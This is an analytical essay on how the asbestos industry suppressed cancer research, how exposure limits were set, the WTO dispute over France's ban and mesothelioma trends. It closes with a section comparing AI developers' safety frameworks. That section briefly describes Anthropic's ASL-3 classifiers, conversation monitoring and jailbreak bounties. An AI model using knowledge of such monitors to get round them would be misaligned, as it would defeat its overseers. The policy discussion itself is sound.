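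The sponsors read the results before publication. In a confidential letter of October 1948, an officer of Keasbey & Mattison (1948), an asbestos manufacturer, thanked Brown for a copy of the laboratory's new report and his comments on it. The officer also accepted an invitation to lunch in Johns-Manville's board room on 11 November, presumably to discuss the report. Castleman and Ziem write that the manufacturers wanted to publish some of Gardner's results, but not the animal studies in which asbestos caused lung cancer, and that Vorwald complied. The paper he published with two colleagues in 1951 repeated Gardner's descriptions of scarring almost word for word and did not mention the tumours.

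Schepers had seen the missing material. In 1949 the South African government sent him to find out whether chrysotile caused cancer in people. In the laboratory's files he found slides from Gardner's mice and a folder marked "Quebec Asbestos Workers", which held nine cases of lung cancer and two of mesothelioma. He then went to Quebec, where the companies' clinic doctors, Kenneth Smith and Paul Cartier, told him they knew of only six lung cancers among about 6,000 current workers. They had never heard of the 11 cases in the folder. Ivan Sabourin, the chief lawyer of the Quebec Asbestos Mining Association (QAMA), told Schepers that he had carried the case material to Gardner himself between 1944 and 1946. Sabourin was collecting cancer cases among retired men because workers had begun to demand compensation.

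When Schepers returned to the laboratory, Vorwald reprimanded him for talking, and the slides of the mouse cancers were missing from the files. Brown asked him to withdraw the thesis in which he had reported his findings, then flew to South Africa to try to retrieve the copy Schepers had sent to the government there. Schepers published this account more than 40 years later, and his memory is the only source for some of the conversations in it. However, anyone can compare the 1951 paper with Gardner's notes and see that the paper omits the tumours.

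### The experiment at the official limit

Between 1951 and 1953 the laboratory ran a better experiment, which Gardner had designed and QAMA paid for. It used cancer-resistant mice and a control group. Each day 179 mice breathed chrysotile dust at about 5 mppcf, which was ACGIH's limit at the time. After 14 months about 17 of them (9.5%) had lung tumours, compared with about 10 (5.5%) of the 181 mice that breathed clean air. Chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly 15% of the time. According to Schepers, the exposed mice had 5.7 times the tumour risk of the others by the end of their lives.

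When Schepers succeeded Vorwald as director, he found the statistician's report. He could not check what kinds of tumour the mice had, because Vorwald had taken the slides with him to Wayne State University. Schepers took the figures to Vorwald and urged him to publish, since his contract with QAMA no longer bound him. Vorwald never published them, and Schepers notes that Vorwald had worked for almost three decades as an expert witness for the asbestos companies.

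Nobody can now assess this study properly, because neither the slides nor the full data were published. It cannot show what 5 mppcf does to a person, but it was a controlled test of chrysotile at the concentration American authorities called acceptable, and the result was bad.

Sponsors could also limit what a laboratory found without suppressing results. Owens-Illinois Glass paid Saranac to test Kaylo, an insulation material that contained about 15% asbestos. The company wanted to know whether the dust would harm its staff or customers, so the laboratory killed some of the animals every three months to catch the first signs of damage. Few were left alive by the age at which cancer was likely. The study, which Schepers and two colleagues published in 1955, contained no findings on cancer because it wasn't designed to look for it.

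### Turner & Newall and Doll's draft

Richard Doll had wanted to study asbestos and lung cancer since 1948, when he told Merewether that he did not find the evidence very convincing but would "like to look into it a bit further". *An Epidemiologist at Work* (Beckett, 2002) traces the story through Doll's papers. Doll first approached Cape Asbestos, Turner & Newall's main competitor. Its medical officer was willing to help but found the company's records "exceedingly scrappy". In April 1953 John Knox, the medical officer at Turner & Newall's Rochdale factory, offered Doll some data. Knox had his employer's permission to consult a statistician.

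Doll's draft put the lung cancer risk of long-serving men at ten times the normal rate, which the board had not expected. The directors refused to let Knox appear as co-author because his name would have identified the factory. They used Knox to try to talk Doll out of publishing, and in 1954 they had a barrister's letter drafted that called publication "wholly premature and undesirable", but they never sent it. Doll's paper came out in 1955 under his name alone and did not identify the company.

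Tweedale adds that Doll revised his drafts before publication, and that some critics believe company pressure led to the passages suggesting that dust control had already removed the danger. Doll's papers hold four versions of the text, so historians can see what changed, but they can't tell why from the drafts alone.

Turner & Newall later had more success in controlling what researchers published. William Kerns, Knox's successor, resigned in 1965, partly because the company would not let him publish cases of mesothelioma. In the 1970s the company persuaded Doll and Julian Peto to publish nothing without its approval. After Peto presented early results in America in 1976 and the *Sunday Times* reported them, Doll apologised to the company and promised that nobody would use the data publicly without its consent. Peto then sent the managers drafts of the paper that cast doubt on the British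 limit. He refused their request to cut a passage on how chrysotile reaches the lining of the chest, but accepted some of their other suggestions.

These disputes stayed private for decades. Barry Castleman, an environmental consultant who has often testified for plaintiffs, began to piece together the 1955 episode about 30 years later. The full record came out because the Chase Manhattan Bank sued Turner & Newall over the cost of removing asbestos from its New York headquarters. Chase lost the case in 1995, but its lawyers had microfilmed much of Turner & Newall's archive.

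### The study of the Quebec miners

After Doll's paper, the Quebec companies wanted a study of their own workers. QAMA commissioned one from the Industrial Hygiene Foundation in Pittsburgh, and Braun and Walmer delivered the results to QAMA in September 1957 in *An Epidemiological Study of Lung Cancer in Asbestos Miners*. Daniel Braun and the statistician David Truan published a version in 1958. The unpublished 1957 report survives as a plaintiff's exhibit from a lawsuit.

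The study followed 5,958 men who were working in the industry in 1950 and had at least five years' service. By the end of 1955, 187 had died, nine from proven lung cancer and three from suspected lung cancer. The report's comparison with the general population implies that about eight lung cancers would have been expected. Among the larger group, at Thetford Mines, the researchers expected five and found six, or nine with the suspected cases. They judged that even nine was not a statistically significant excess. They also found that lung cancer was no more common in dustier jobs, which they called strong evidence that asbestos did not cause it.

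This observation was probably accurate, but the study would probably have missed a moderate excess of lung cancer. Two-thirds of the men were under 45, 70% had worked for less than 20 years, and men who had retired before 1950 were not included. McGill University researchers later found about 25% more lung cancer than normal among Quebec miners between 1951 and 1975. If the true excess was that large, a study with eight expected deaths had roughly a one in seven chance of finding a significant result.

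Braun and Walmer were also struck that all 12 men with lung cancer smoked, while none of the 1,265 non-smokers had it. This doesn't show that smoking was to blame and asbestos was not. If non-smokers have a tenth of a smoker's risk, only about a third of a case would be expected among so few men over six years, whether or not asbestos raised their risk.

A more serious problem is that the report's review of earlier research discounted Nordmann and Sorge's experiment, which had produced lung tumours in mice with asbestos. Braun and Walmer's reason was that no other investigator had duplicated it. Gardner had obtained similar tumours by 1943, and QAMA had paid for the second Saranac study. Schepers says he told Smith and Sabourin about Gardner's mice in 1949, and that the laboratory reported its later results to QAMA in 1952 and 1954. Braun and Walmer thanked Smith and Sabourin for their help.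 The two researchers probably did not know about the mice or the file of retired workers' cancers at Saranac, which by then held more than 70 cases, but their sponsor's lawyer knew about both.

The changes between the report and the published paper are also disputed. RightOnCanada's *McGill's dismissal of complaints alleging improprieties in its asbestos industry funded research* (2013), a complaint by David Egilman and two Canadian critics of the industry, says that the report found a statistically significant increase in lung cancer and that the 1958 paper replaced this with a statement that there was none. That does not match the report's findings for the workforce as a whole. The report analysed lung cancer among men with asbestosis separately, and the conclusion missing from the paper probably concerned them.

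### Industry consultants on the limits committee

Some of the scientists who did this confidential work also helped to set the American limit. Castleman and Ziem found asbestos consultants on the ACGIH committee from its first years. Manfred Bowditch, a member in 1946 and 1947, was trying to complete Saranac's contracts with the asbestos companies at the same time. Vorwald sat on the committee from 1951 to 1956, and in those years also evaluated at least 30 cases of asbestosis and cancer for companies, many of them facing compensation claims. He had the interim results of the mouse experiment at 5 mppcf by mid-1952, and the committee kept 5 mppcf on its list for his remaining four years as a member.

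Paul Gross of the Industrial Hygiene Foundation, which had carried out QAMA's study, joined the committee in 1964 and chaired its subcommittee on dusts. He had consulted for Johns-Manville in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1969, as a member of a US Public Health Service committee, he secretly passed drafts of its report to three asbestos companies. The foundation's president told the companies he would try to have Gross introduce "needed corrections". When ACGIH proposed special treatment for crocidolite in 1968, it asked for comments to be sent either to its chairman or to an anonymous data repository at the foundation.

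Company influence on the committee extended beyond asbestos. Castleman and Ziem count 104 substances, more than a sixth of the 1986 list, for which the committee relied heavily on unpublished information from companies, including 15 for which it had no other information. Most of the documents had disappeared when Castleman and Ziem tried to obtain them. From 1970, employees of Dow and DuPont served as official liaison members and took primary responsibility for some of their own companies' chemicals. Hervey Elkins, a state health official who had served on the committee for years, complained in 1975 that industry representatives often recommended limits well above the levels they allowed in their own plants.

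It is harder to show that these men kept the asbestos limit high. Castleman and Ziem could consult committee files only from the late 1950s on, after Vorwald had left, and they quote no discussion in which he or Gross defended 5 mppcf. The committee was just as slow to act on arsenic. The case against Vorwald is strong because he failed to tell his colleagues that mice breathing dust at their limit were developing tumours, though he could have.

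### The McGill studies

Quebec's mine owners also helped pay for the most influential research on chrysotile, the long study of Quebec miners led by J. Corbett McDonald at McGill. RightOnCanada's complaint cites a November 1964 letter in which McDonald asked Johns-Manville for support. The money came through an institute that QAMA had set up, with a board of asbestos executives. QAMA's minutes for November 1966 record unanimous support for McDonald's proposal. They also record a feeling that the association should follow the tobacco industry's example and control the research itself instead of leaving it to universities or the government.

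McDonald did not always make this plain. At an OSHA hearing in the early 1970s he said he was independent of any asbestos producer. When the journalist Paul Brodeur asked him about support from Johns-Manville, McDonald replied that the company and other mining firms helped to fund a body that gave research grants, which he called "a very indirect relationship". Brodeur then pointed out that one of McDonald's papers thanked QAMA's institute for a grant, and McDonald agreed. Of the 36 papers the complainants checked, 14 acknowledged QAMA's money and 14 named no funder.

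The complainants' most serious charge was that the researchers had manipulated data. In a 1998 paper on lung cancer, McDonald and his colleagues explained that some of their calculations made asbestos look protective. They merged neighbouring dust categories until this effect disappeared, and admitted "a degree of arbitrariness". The complainants say that the raw data showed less lung cancer at higher doses, and that the researchers deleted points until exposure appeared "innocuous".

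This overstates what the passage describes. Each calculation estimated the effects of 13 exposure measures, and at least one estimate was negative each time, which is to be expected from noisy data. A negative estimate implies that exposure was protective, so removing it makes asbestos look more harmful. The phrase "essentially innocuous" had also appeared a year earlier, in a paper that compared the miners' death rates with those of other Quebec men. The episode does confirm that the old dust readings were poor. A 1974 Quebec study found that the best correlation between impinger and fibre counts improved predictions by only 13%.

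The complaint raised a better question about tremolite. McDonald had argued that miners at the centre of the district had more mesothelioma because their ore contained more tremolite, an amphibole, and he cited lung measurements by a colleague, Patrick Sébastien. Sébastien told the complainants that he had never compared the central mines with the others. McGill replied that the data could exist outside his paper. At least three of the central mines were underground and dustier, which could account for some of the difference in mesothelioma.

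McGill reviewed the allegations against McDonald twice in 2012. In April a preliminary review found no evidence of misconduct, but the dean of medicine, David Eidelman, said the faculty lacked the records to judge definitively, according to The McGill Daily's *No evidence of research misconduct so far*. Abraham Fuks, the university's research integrity officer, then conducted a longer inquiry. He concluded that McDonald had properly acknowledged his funding, that nothing suggested the sponsors had influenced the analysis, and that no further investigation was warranted, according to McGill University's *Report finds no evidence of research misconduct* (2012). Schachtman Law's *Egilman's Allegations Against McDonald and His Epidemiologic Research Are Baseless* treats this as a complete vindication.

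Fuks was judging McDonald, a former professor at his own university, and the complainants say Fuks could not obtain the original data or identify the mines. They asked for an independent review, but they did not show that the companies had changed a result, and McDonald's team did report that asbestos caused lung cancer. In a statement from McGill University (2012), Eidelman made the fair point that holding a minority view is not misconduct. The clearest fault in the record is the way McDonald described his funding at the hearing.

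### Experts paid on both sides

Many of the people who write this history are paid for work in litigation. Doll gave affidavits for Johns-Manville and Turner & Newall. In one he wrote that he had always received the company's cooperation, but he didn't mention its attempt to stop his paper. In 1985 Turner & Newall gave money to Green College, Oxford, where Doll had been the first head. By 1986 McDonald had testified for asbestos companies at least seven times. Egilman has testified for both manufacturers and workers, while Peto stayed out of court.

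Historians are partly divided along the same lines. Peter Bartrip, writing about Britain, argues that studies of the subject suffer from "that most beguiling, though misleading, of distractions, hindsight". Corn and Corn, like Barlow and colleagues, stress the limits of the instruments. All of them can cite a large published literature. A doctor in 1940 could quickly have found out whether asbestos scarred lungs, and by 1943 the German government had accepted that it caused lung cancer.

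The British health department also withheld two reports on asbestos until public pressure forced it to release them in 1975. The reports came from inquiries that Doll chaired in 1968 and 1971, and concluded that asbestos posed a cancer risk to the public and that no exposure was "completely free from risk".

Baur and Frank take the opposite view, that industry manipulation delayed knowledge of the link between asbestos and cancer and so shaped law and policy. The two accounts conflict less than either side suggests, because they mostly concern different periods and kinds of evidence.

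### How much of the delay concealment explains

Concealment explains little of what experts believed about asbestosis. Merewether and Price published their findings on the disease in 1930, and the American limit of 1946 existed because everyone involved knew that the dust scarred lungs. By staying silent, Simpson and Brown hid the danger from workers and customers, who might have demanded cleaner air or refused the work.

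Withholding explains more in the case of cancer, mainly between 1943 and 1955. In those years the companies or their consultants held Gardner's tumour findings, a growing file of cancer cases among retired Quebec miners, and the results of a controlled experiment at the official limit. All of this evidence concerned chrysotile, the fibre that most factories used and that the industry later defended as the safe kind. If it had been published in the early 1950s, it would have reached ACGIH before Doll's paper and would have been hard to dismiss as peculiar to British textile mills. It would also have removed the argument that nobody had repeated the German experiment.

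ACGIH might not have acted on the Saranac findings even if it had seen them. The committee kept its limit of 5 mppcf after Doll's paper in 1955, after Lynch and two colleagues published their own experiment in 1957, in which mice exposed to asbestos developed many lung tumours, and after Selikoff's paper in 1964, by which time the published evidence was stronger than anything in the Saranac files. Secrecy cannot explain why ACGIH still listed the old limit from 1964 to 1974. A better explanation is that the committee had no cancer data of its own, was partly staffed by industry consultants, and was used to treating a published number as settled.

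## Whether controls worked where asbestos was used

Even if the evidence behind an exposure limit is complete and honest, the limit protects only workers whose employers comply with it. Supporters of controlled use say employers can comply by using ventilation, wet methods, special tools and masks, and their best examples come from mines and factories. But the people who fitted, cut, repaired and removed asbestos products worked in places that were much harder to control, and many did not know they were handling asbestos.

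### Factories

Dust is easiest to control in a factory. The machines don't move, so an engineer can fit a hood over each one. The same people come in every day, so a manager can train them and an inspector can find them. In the 1930s, simple fans cut the dust at the looms of one Pennsylvania mill by more than two-thirds.

Employers who could control the dust did not always do so. Turner & Newall later estimated that the average dust in some jobs at its Rochdale factory in 1972 was up to thirteen times the British limit, though it had reason to estimate high. In the United States, according to Schachtman Law, some states copied ACGIH's limit into law but failed to enforce it, and others had no limit.

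For poorer countries the evidence comes mostly from journalists. Around 2010 ICIJ investigated half a dozen countries and found patchy protection and widespread exposure to dust. Authorities in Ahmedabad, India, brought four criminal cases against the owners of one asbestos-cement factory, alleging serious breaches of health rules. At least 75 of its employees had developed lung cancer over the previous decade, but nobody can say how far that exceeds the normal number without knowing how many people worked there. Clément Godbout of the Chrysotile Institute told ICIJ that the large Indian factories controlled their dust well, though some smaller ones might not follow the rules. He also said his institute had no power to interfere in other countries, which left enforcement to the governments of importing countries.

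### Shipyards

The wartime survey of American shipyards by Fleischer and colleagues measured dust both in fixed workshops and aboard ships, where the workplace kept changing. In each yard some men cut and sewed insulation in a shop while others fitted it on board. One of the two navy yards had a cutting table that drew air down through small holes in its surface. Dust at the table averaged 4.2 million particles per cubic foot (mppcf), against 6.1 to 20.5 for the same work in the other three yards. Sawing and cement mixing were much dustier, so the yard's workshops as a whole averaged 26.9 mppcf, and its ships averaged 128.

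At the other navy yard the ships averaged 142 mppcf. The air on ships in the government's own yards therefore had more than 25 times as much dust as its guideline of 5 mppcf allowed. The two private yards averaged 49 and 11 mppcf. Fleischer and colleagues found no one wearing a respirator on the ships in the two navy yards. They proposed ordinary ventilation, enough to change the air in an engine room five times an hour and in a small compartment 10 to 15 times.

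These counts are higher than the men's actual exposure to asbestos, because most of the dust came from other materials. Asbestos alone averaged 2.8 mppcf on the ships at one navy yard and 0.02 at the other. The instrument was also lighter and simpler than the one used to set the guideline. But the guideline covered all dust, so the yards exceeded it, and 2.8 mppcf is about 100 asbestos particles per cubic centimetre of air.

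Schachtman Law argues that the government broke its own standard so often that it no longer mattered in practice whether 5 mppcf protected workers from asbestosis. By the early 1960s asbestosis was increasingly common among insulators, who moved from site to site much as the pipe coverers did. Either the limit was too high, or employers were exceeding it, or both. Death and disease rates cannot distinguish these explanations without air measurements, which most insulation jobs lacked.

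### Building sites, garages and homes

By the 1990s, building workers were among the people most exposed to chrysotile. Much of the evidence on their exposure comes from a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute in which Canada challenged France's ban on asbestos. The table lists figures that the two sides gave the WTO alongside the pipe-cutting measurements by Perry and colleagues.

| Work | Fibres per cc | What the figure measures | Put forward by |
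| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handling asbestos-cement pipe | 0.0025 | Average with controls in place | Canada, citing OSHA |
| Handling brake linings | 0.0029 | Average | Canada, citing OSHA |
| Handling asbestos-cement sheet | 0.0073 | Average with controls in place | Canada, citing OSHA |
| Sawing by hand under the international standard | about 3 | Level during the work | European Communities |
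| Cutting old pipe with a powered saw, above ground | 0.8 | Half-hour average | Perry and colleagues |
| The same, in a trench | 10.6 | Half-hour average | Perry and colleagues |
| Grinding roof sheets in the open air | 41 | Peak | European Communities |

The highest figure is about 16,000 times the lowest, but both could be correct. Canada's numbers are averages for workers whose employers applied the controls, while the 41 f/cc is a peak for a roofer using a grinder. At that concentration, a roofer inhales as many fibres in 70 seconds as he would in an eight-hour shift at 0.1 f/cc. Five seconds would match a whole shift at Canada's average for sheets. His exposure therefore depends mainly on whether he ever uses the wrong tool, which an average for careful workers does not measure.

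The international standard for this work, ISO 7337, did not prevent such exposures. *WTO Confidential* (Castleman, 2000) reports that it allowed workers to use certain tools, including circular saws and lathes, without an attachment to catch dust. According to Castleman, when the standards body was pressed for measurements of what workers breathed, it sent only the title pages of industry publications. Castleman advised the European side in the dispute, so this is an opponent's account.

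Canada had a better case on brake repair. Garages are fixed workplaces, and the average exposure Canada cited for mechanics is about a thirty-fourth of the American limit. Canada also relied on a 1994 study of mesothelioma among car mechanics. The scientists who advised the WTO pointed out the study's weaknesses and presented statistics suggesting that asbestos had harmed mechanics. Canada had made no specific claim about brakes, so the dispute did not settle whether controls worked in brake repair.

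At home there is no employer to apply an exposure limit. The scientists accepted that asbestos cement releases few fibres as it weathers, but they were concerned about people working on it.

### Canada's case against the French ban

France's ban took effect on 1 January 1997. Trade rules let a country restrict imports when "necessary" to protect health, and a ban is not necessary if the country could reasonably use a measure that achieves the same goal with less harm to trade. Canada argued that controlled use was such a measure. It blamed asbestos deaths on past uses and said that chrysotile bound in dense cement posed no detectable risk.

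In December 1999, a month before the scientific hearing, Canada explained what it meant by controlled use. Distributors and manufacturers would need a permit to import asbestos. They could sell their products only to licensed companies with trained and licensed workers, and would take back any unused products. Special centres would cut pipes and sheets to size so that nobody had to saw them on site. Manufacturers would have to visit and monitor their customers and report on them to the government, or lose their permits.

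The WTO panel had appointed four scientists to advise it, and Castleman records their replies. William Musk, an Australian chest physician, said that the scheme needed a kind of enforcement that he had not known to exist anywhere, and that it would miss electricians, plumbers and others who worked on products already in place. The pathologist Donald Henderson compared it to car makers policing customers who drove dangerously, and thought it "fine in principle" but unworkable in Australia. The epidemiologist Nicholas de Klerk asked whether there was any precedent for it, and Canada's lawyer declined to answer. Peter Infante, an American epidemiologist, described photographs of asbestos lying everywhere in Morocco, which imported Canadian chrysotile.

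Canada later objected that these men had no expertise in controlled use. But it had recommended Infante, commented favourably on the other three, and opposed none of the four when the panel chose them.

In its September 2000 report, the panel accepted that controls could probably work in mining, in manufacturing, and in the removal and destruction of asbestos. It thought they were less feasible in building, where workers moved between many sites and sometimes had little training, and even less feasible for undeclared workers and people doing their own repairs. France's limit before the ban was 0.1 f/cc, and the international standards that Canada cited allowed more. To meet the French limit, an employer would have to restrict the number of workers, limit the work to certain areas and contain the dust completely. One of the scientists said that even these measures could not guarantee that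 exposure stayed within the limit, and another said that 0.1 f/cc still left a significant risk.

The panel did not accept the difficulty of enforcement as an excuse for France. It expected a country with advanced labour laws and specialised inspectors to spend what its health goals required. Its conclusion about building sites is more significant because France was one of the countries best able to enforce a limit. Castleman complains that the panel took no testimony on Asia, Africa or Latin America, where most of Canada's customers were and where uncontrolled use was normal.

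Canada appealed, arguing that France could reject an alternative only if it was impossible to carry out. The Appellate Body disagreed in WTO's *European Communities* (2001). France had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos disease, and nobody could reasonably expect it to adopt a measure that let the same risk continue. The Appellate Body also held that France did not have to quantify the risk, and that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority opinion. It overturned the panel's finding that chrysotile and its substitutes were "like" products, because the panel had refused to consider that chrysotile causes cancer.

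The legal result depends heavily on France's goal of no further risk, because any measure that leaves some exposure fails to meet it, however well the measure works. A government willing to accept one extra death per 1,000 workers could reach a different answer from the same evidence. The panel's findings about building sites do not depend on the goal, but they rest on indirect evidence. The scientists confirmed that nobody had studied the effects of chrysotile on building workers, so the panel inferred the danger from dust measurements and from deaths among factory workers.

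It found that controlled use in general had yet to be proven, which is weaker than finding that it had failed. In a 2013 letter quoted in Hazards, a British workplace safety magazine, 143 scientists and organisations likewise said that "safe use" of chrysotile has never been documented.

### The lag between use and deaths

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publishes annual figures on mesothelioma deaths, most recently in *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026).

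| | Heaviest use of asbestos | Mesothelioma deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | 1950 to 1980 | Level at about 2,500 a year in the 2010s; 2,255 in 2023; 2,146 in 2024 |
| United States | Peak in 1973 | Still increasing over the period 1990 to 2023 |

British mesothelioma deaths peaked about half a century after the middle of the period of heavy asbestos use. AirQualityNews' *Mesothelioma deaths rise despite decades of asbestos controls* reports that the numbers of Americans diagnosed with the disease and dying from it are both still rising, 50 years after consumption peaked. The finding comes from University of Miami researchers who analysed trends in all 50 states. A larger and older population will have more cases even if the risk at each age stays the same, so a rising count does not show that individual risk is growing.

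HSE's figures by year of birth show why deaths lag behind asbestos use. Men born between 1935 and 1939 have had some of the highest mesothelioma death rates at every age. A man born in 1937 was 20 in 1957, in the middle of the period of heavy use, and turned 75 in 2012. More than 70% of people who die of mesothelioma in Britain are now over 75, while death rates among people under 75 have been falling for some time.

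Deaths in any year are therefore poor evidence of how well that year's controls worked. In the early 1970s Britain was using asbestos on a huge scale and had about 250 mesothelioma deaths a year. In the 2010s, after banning asbestos, it had ten times as many. Someone who judged controls by current deaths would have wrongly approved of them in 1970 and wrongly condemned them in 2015.

The American limit of 0.1 f/cc, which OSHA adopted in 1994, is still too recent for such a test. Suppose someone started work at that limit in 1994, aged 20, and stays in the trade until 65. By OSHA's mesothelioma equation, and ignoring deaths from other causes, by 2026 this person would have faced only about 4% of their mesothelioma risk up to age 80. Even if the limit were ten times too lax, nearly all of the resulting deaths would still be to come. The same delay applies in India, where most mesotheliomas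 from the asbestos used in 2023 would appear after 2050.

Researchers can get an earlier indication by counting the asbestos fibres in people's lungs. HSE reports that the counts fell steadily among people born between 1945 and 1965, closely matching the fall in their mesothelioma rates up to the age of 50. The counts are lower again in people born later, who are still too young for the disease to show. This is good evidence that exposure fell, but it does not show that controlled use worked, because British consumption collapsed over the same decades and the counts mostly measure amphiboles, which industry had stopped using.

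### Were the deaths caused by exposures nobody would now allow?

Defenders of controlled use reply that today's deaths reflect conditions that ended long ago, and much of HSE's evidence supports them. Shipyard trades still appear on mesothelioma death certificates more often than expected. An earlier British study attributed about 46% of the mesotheliomas among men born in the 1940s to building work, and 17% to carpentry alone. HSE thinks a key cause was insulation board containing amosite, which builders used widely for fire protection. At the WTO, Brazil, which sided with Canada, quoted the European Commission itself as saying that predictions of British deaths related to past exposure to mixed fibres, and that using those predictions alone to justify a ban on chrysotile would be wrong.

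So the British toll is evidence about whether builders handle materials carefully, though it can't be used to estimate how many people a carefully handled chrysotile roof sheet would kill. The carpenters who sawed insulation board did not work in a ventilated factory, and the limits that Britain set from 1969 did not keep them safe. Defenders of controlled use would need some reason, beyond the lower potency of chrysotile cement dust, to expect builders to treat that material differently.

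Not all the victims had heavy exposure. An earlier study found that only about a third of the mesotheliomas among British women in the 2000s came from their work or from sharing a home with an asbestos worker. HSE attributes much of the rest to a background risk that everyone who lived through the years of peak use faced from buildings and other sources. Nobody measured those exposures, which varied greatly, and some of the women may have been heavily exposed without knowing it. The background risk has since fallen, but it suggests that the mixture of fibres then in use killed people who never handled asbestos at work, whom no workplace limit could have protected.

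### Asbestos still in buildings

Britain still relies on controls for the asbestos already in its buildings. Asbestos-related diseases kill around 5,000 people a year in Britain, according to HSE's *Asbestos-related disease statistics in Great Britain, 2026* (2026). Most of these deaths result from work done decades ago. But among women, mesothelioma accounts for a larger share of deaths in teachers and office staff than in nurses or shop workers. HSE says this may mean that teachers and office staff were somewhat more likely to breathe in asbestos at work, even after 1980.

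Surveyors have found more than 1,650 items containing asbestos in the Palace of Westminster and the rest of the parliamentary estate. The National Organisation of Asbestos Consultants (NORAC, 2026) wants owners to give priority to removing asbestos from schools and hospitals. Removal puts the crew at risk now to spare later occupants and repair workers. The WTO panel thought that controls could work for removal, since the crew knows it is handling asbestos.

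In 2026 HSE changed the rules on who checks asbestos removal work. After a licensed contractor removes asbestos, an analyst must certify, at the end of a four-stage process, that the site is clear. Contractors could appoint the analyst themselves, which gave the analyst a reason to please them. An amendment to the Control of Asbestos Regulations 2012 forbids this, and the industry has until November 2027 to comply. HSE decided not to make accreditation compulsory for firms that survey buildings for asbestos, though it strongly recommends that owners use accredited ones. NORAC broadly supports that decision, which spares some of its members the cost of accreditation.

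The US EPA is evaluating the risk from asbestos already in buildings separately from its 2024 ban, and took comments until September 2026.

HSE expects British mesothelioma deaths to keep falling through the 2030s. Its projections beyond 2040 depend on an assumption about how much asbestos people have breathed since the late 1990s, and death records cannot yet show whether it is right.

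## How AI developers claim to contain dangerous capabilities

The companies that build the most advanced AI models also promise to keep a hazard within limits, but their limits apply to what a model can do. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) have each published a safety framework that lists abilities that would make a model dangerous and describes the protections the company will add if a model acquires them. The companies claim that they can build such models and still prevent a catastrophe.

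Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of disaster from building AI is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He writes that whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. He accepts that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, "but with the right choices, we can make them very small". He calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

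Some people reject this premise and want governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Others doubt the argument without going that far. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work will make the risk acceptable. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models, but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for what the companies are trying to build.

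### One threshold, step by step

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. For each, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

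| | Known weapons | New weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom the model would help | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | A well-funded team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| What they could do with it | Make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage, and use it | Design and use a new weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists they would otherwise need |
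| Anthropic's own plan | Maintain or improve its present protections | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise governments on detecting the threat |
| Its recommendation for the industry | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, which probably requires much stronger security |

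The threshold for new weapons concerns attacks at least as harmful as COVID-19. Anthropic measures a model's help against a world that has only the best AI of 2023, so a model can meet the threshold even if a rival's model is equally helpful.

Developers then test whether a model has reached the threshold. They give it expert questions and laboratory planning tasks, and sometimes compare how well novices do with and without its help. Anthropic's policy does not specify which results would show that a model has reached the threshold, and the company writes that it cannot yet say in detail which tests will decide this. Its staff collect test results and other evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months, and publish a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model.

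In May 2025 Anthropic first applied its stronger protections to a model, Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model could help a novice make a weapon, but it could no longer rule this out. Treating an unclear result as a positive one is cautious, and it is one of the better arguments for the system.

Crossing the threshold triggers protections that Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Separate AI models called classifiers read requests and replies as they appear and block dangerous ones. Afterwards, a cheap model scans every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that defeat the filters, and retrains the classifiers against them. It exempts some trusted users, such as vetted biologists, from certain filters.

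The company must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without its filters. Anthropic does not claim that ASL-3 security would stop every thief, and in May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the standard must withstand. It reasoned that the danger from known weapons came from many people using an unfiltered model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft.

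This reasoning does not apply to new weapons, where a single well-funded team is the threat. For that threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at the level that RAND, an American research institute, calls SL4, which should defeat most standard operations by the leading hacking organisations. Anthropic's own plan promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 but does not commit the company to SL4.

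The last step is deciding whether the protections are good enough. Anthropic's specialists draft the Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the company's case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make the danger unavoidable.

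Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out important information. Crossing either weapons threshold does not by itself require a review, although the trust can ask for one at any time.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines two levels of capability, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or carry out the whole process without people. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and it also requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to severe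 risks.

An internal Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The choice of safeguards therefore depends largely on what managers consider sufficient. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the kinds of safeguards OpenAI lists against misuse, but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

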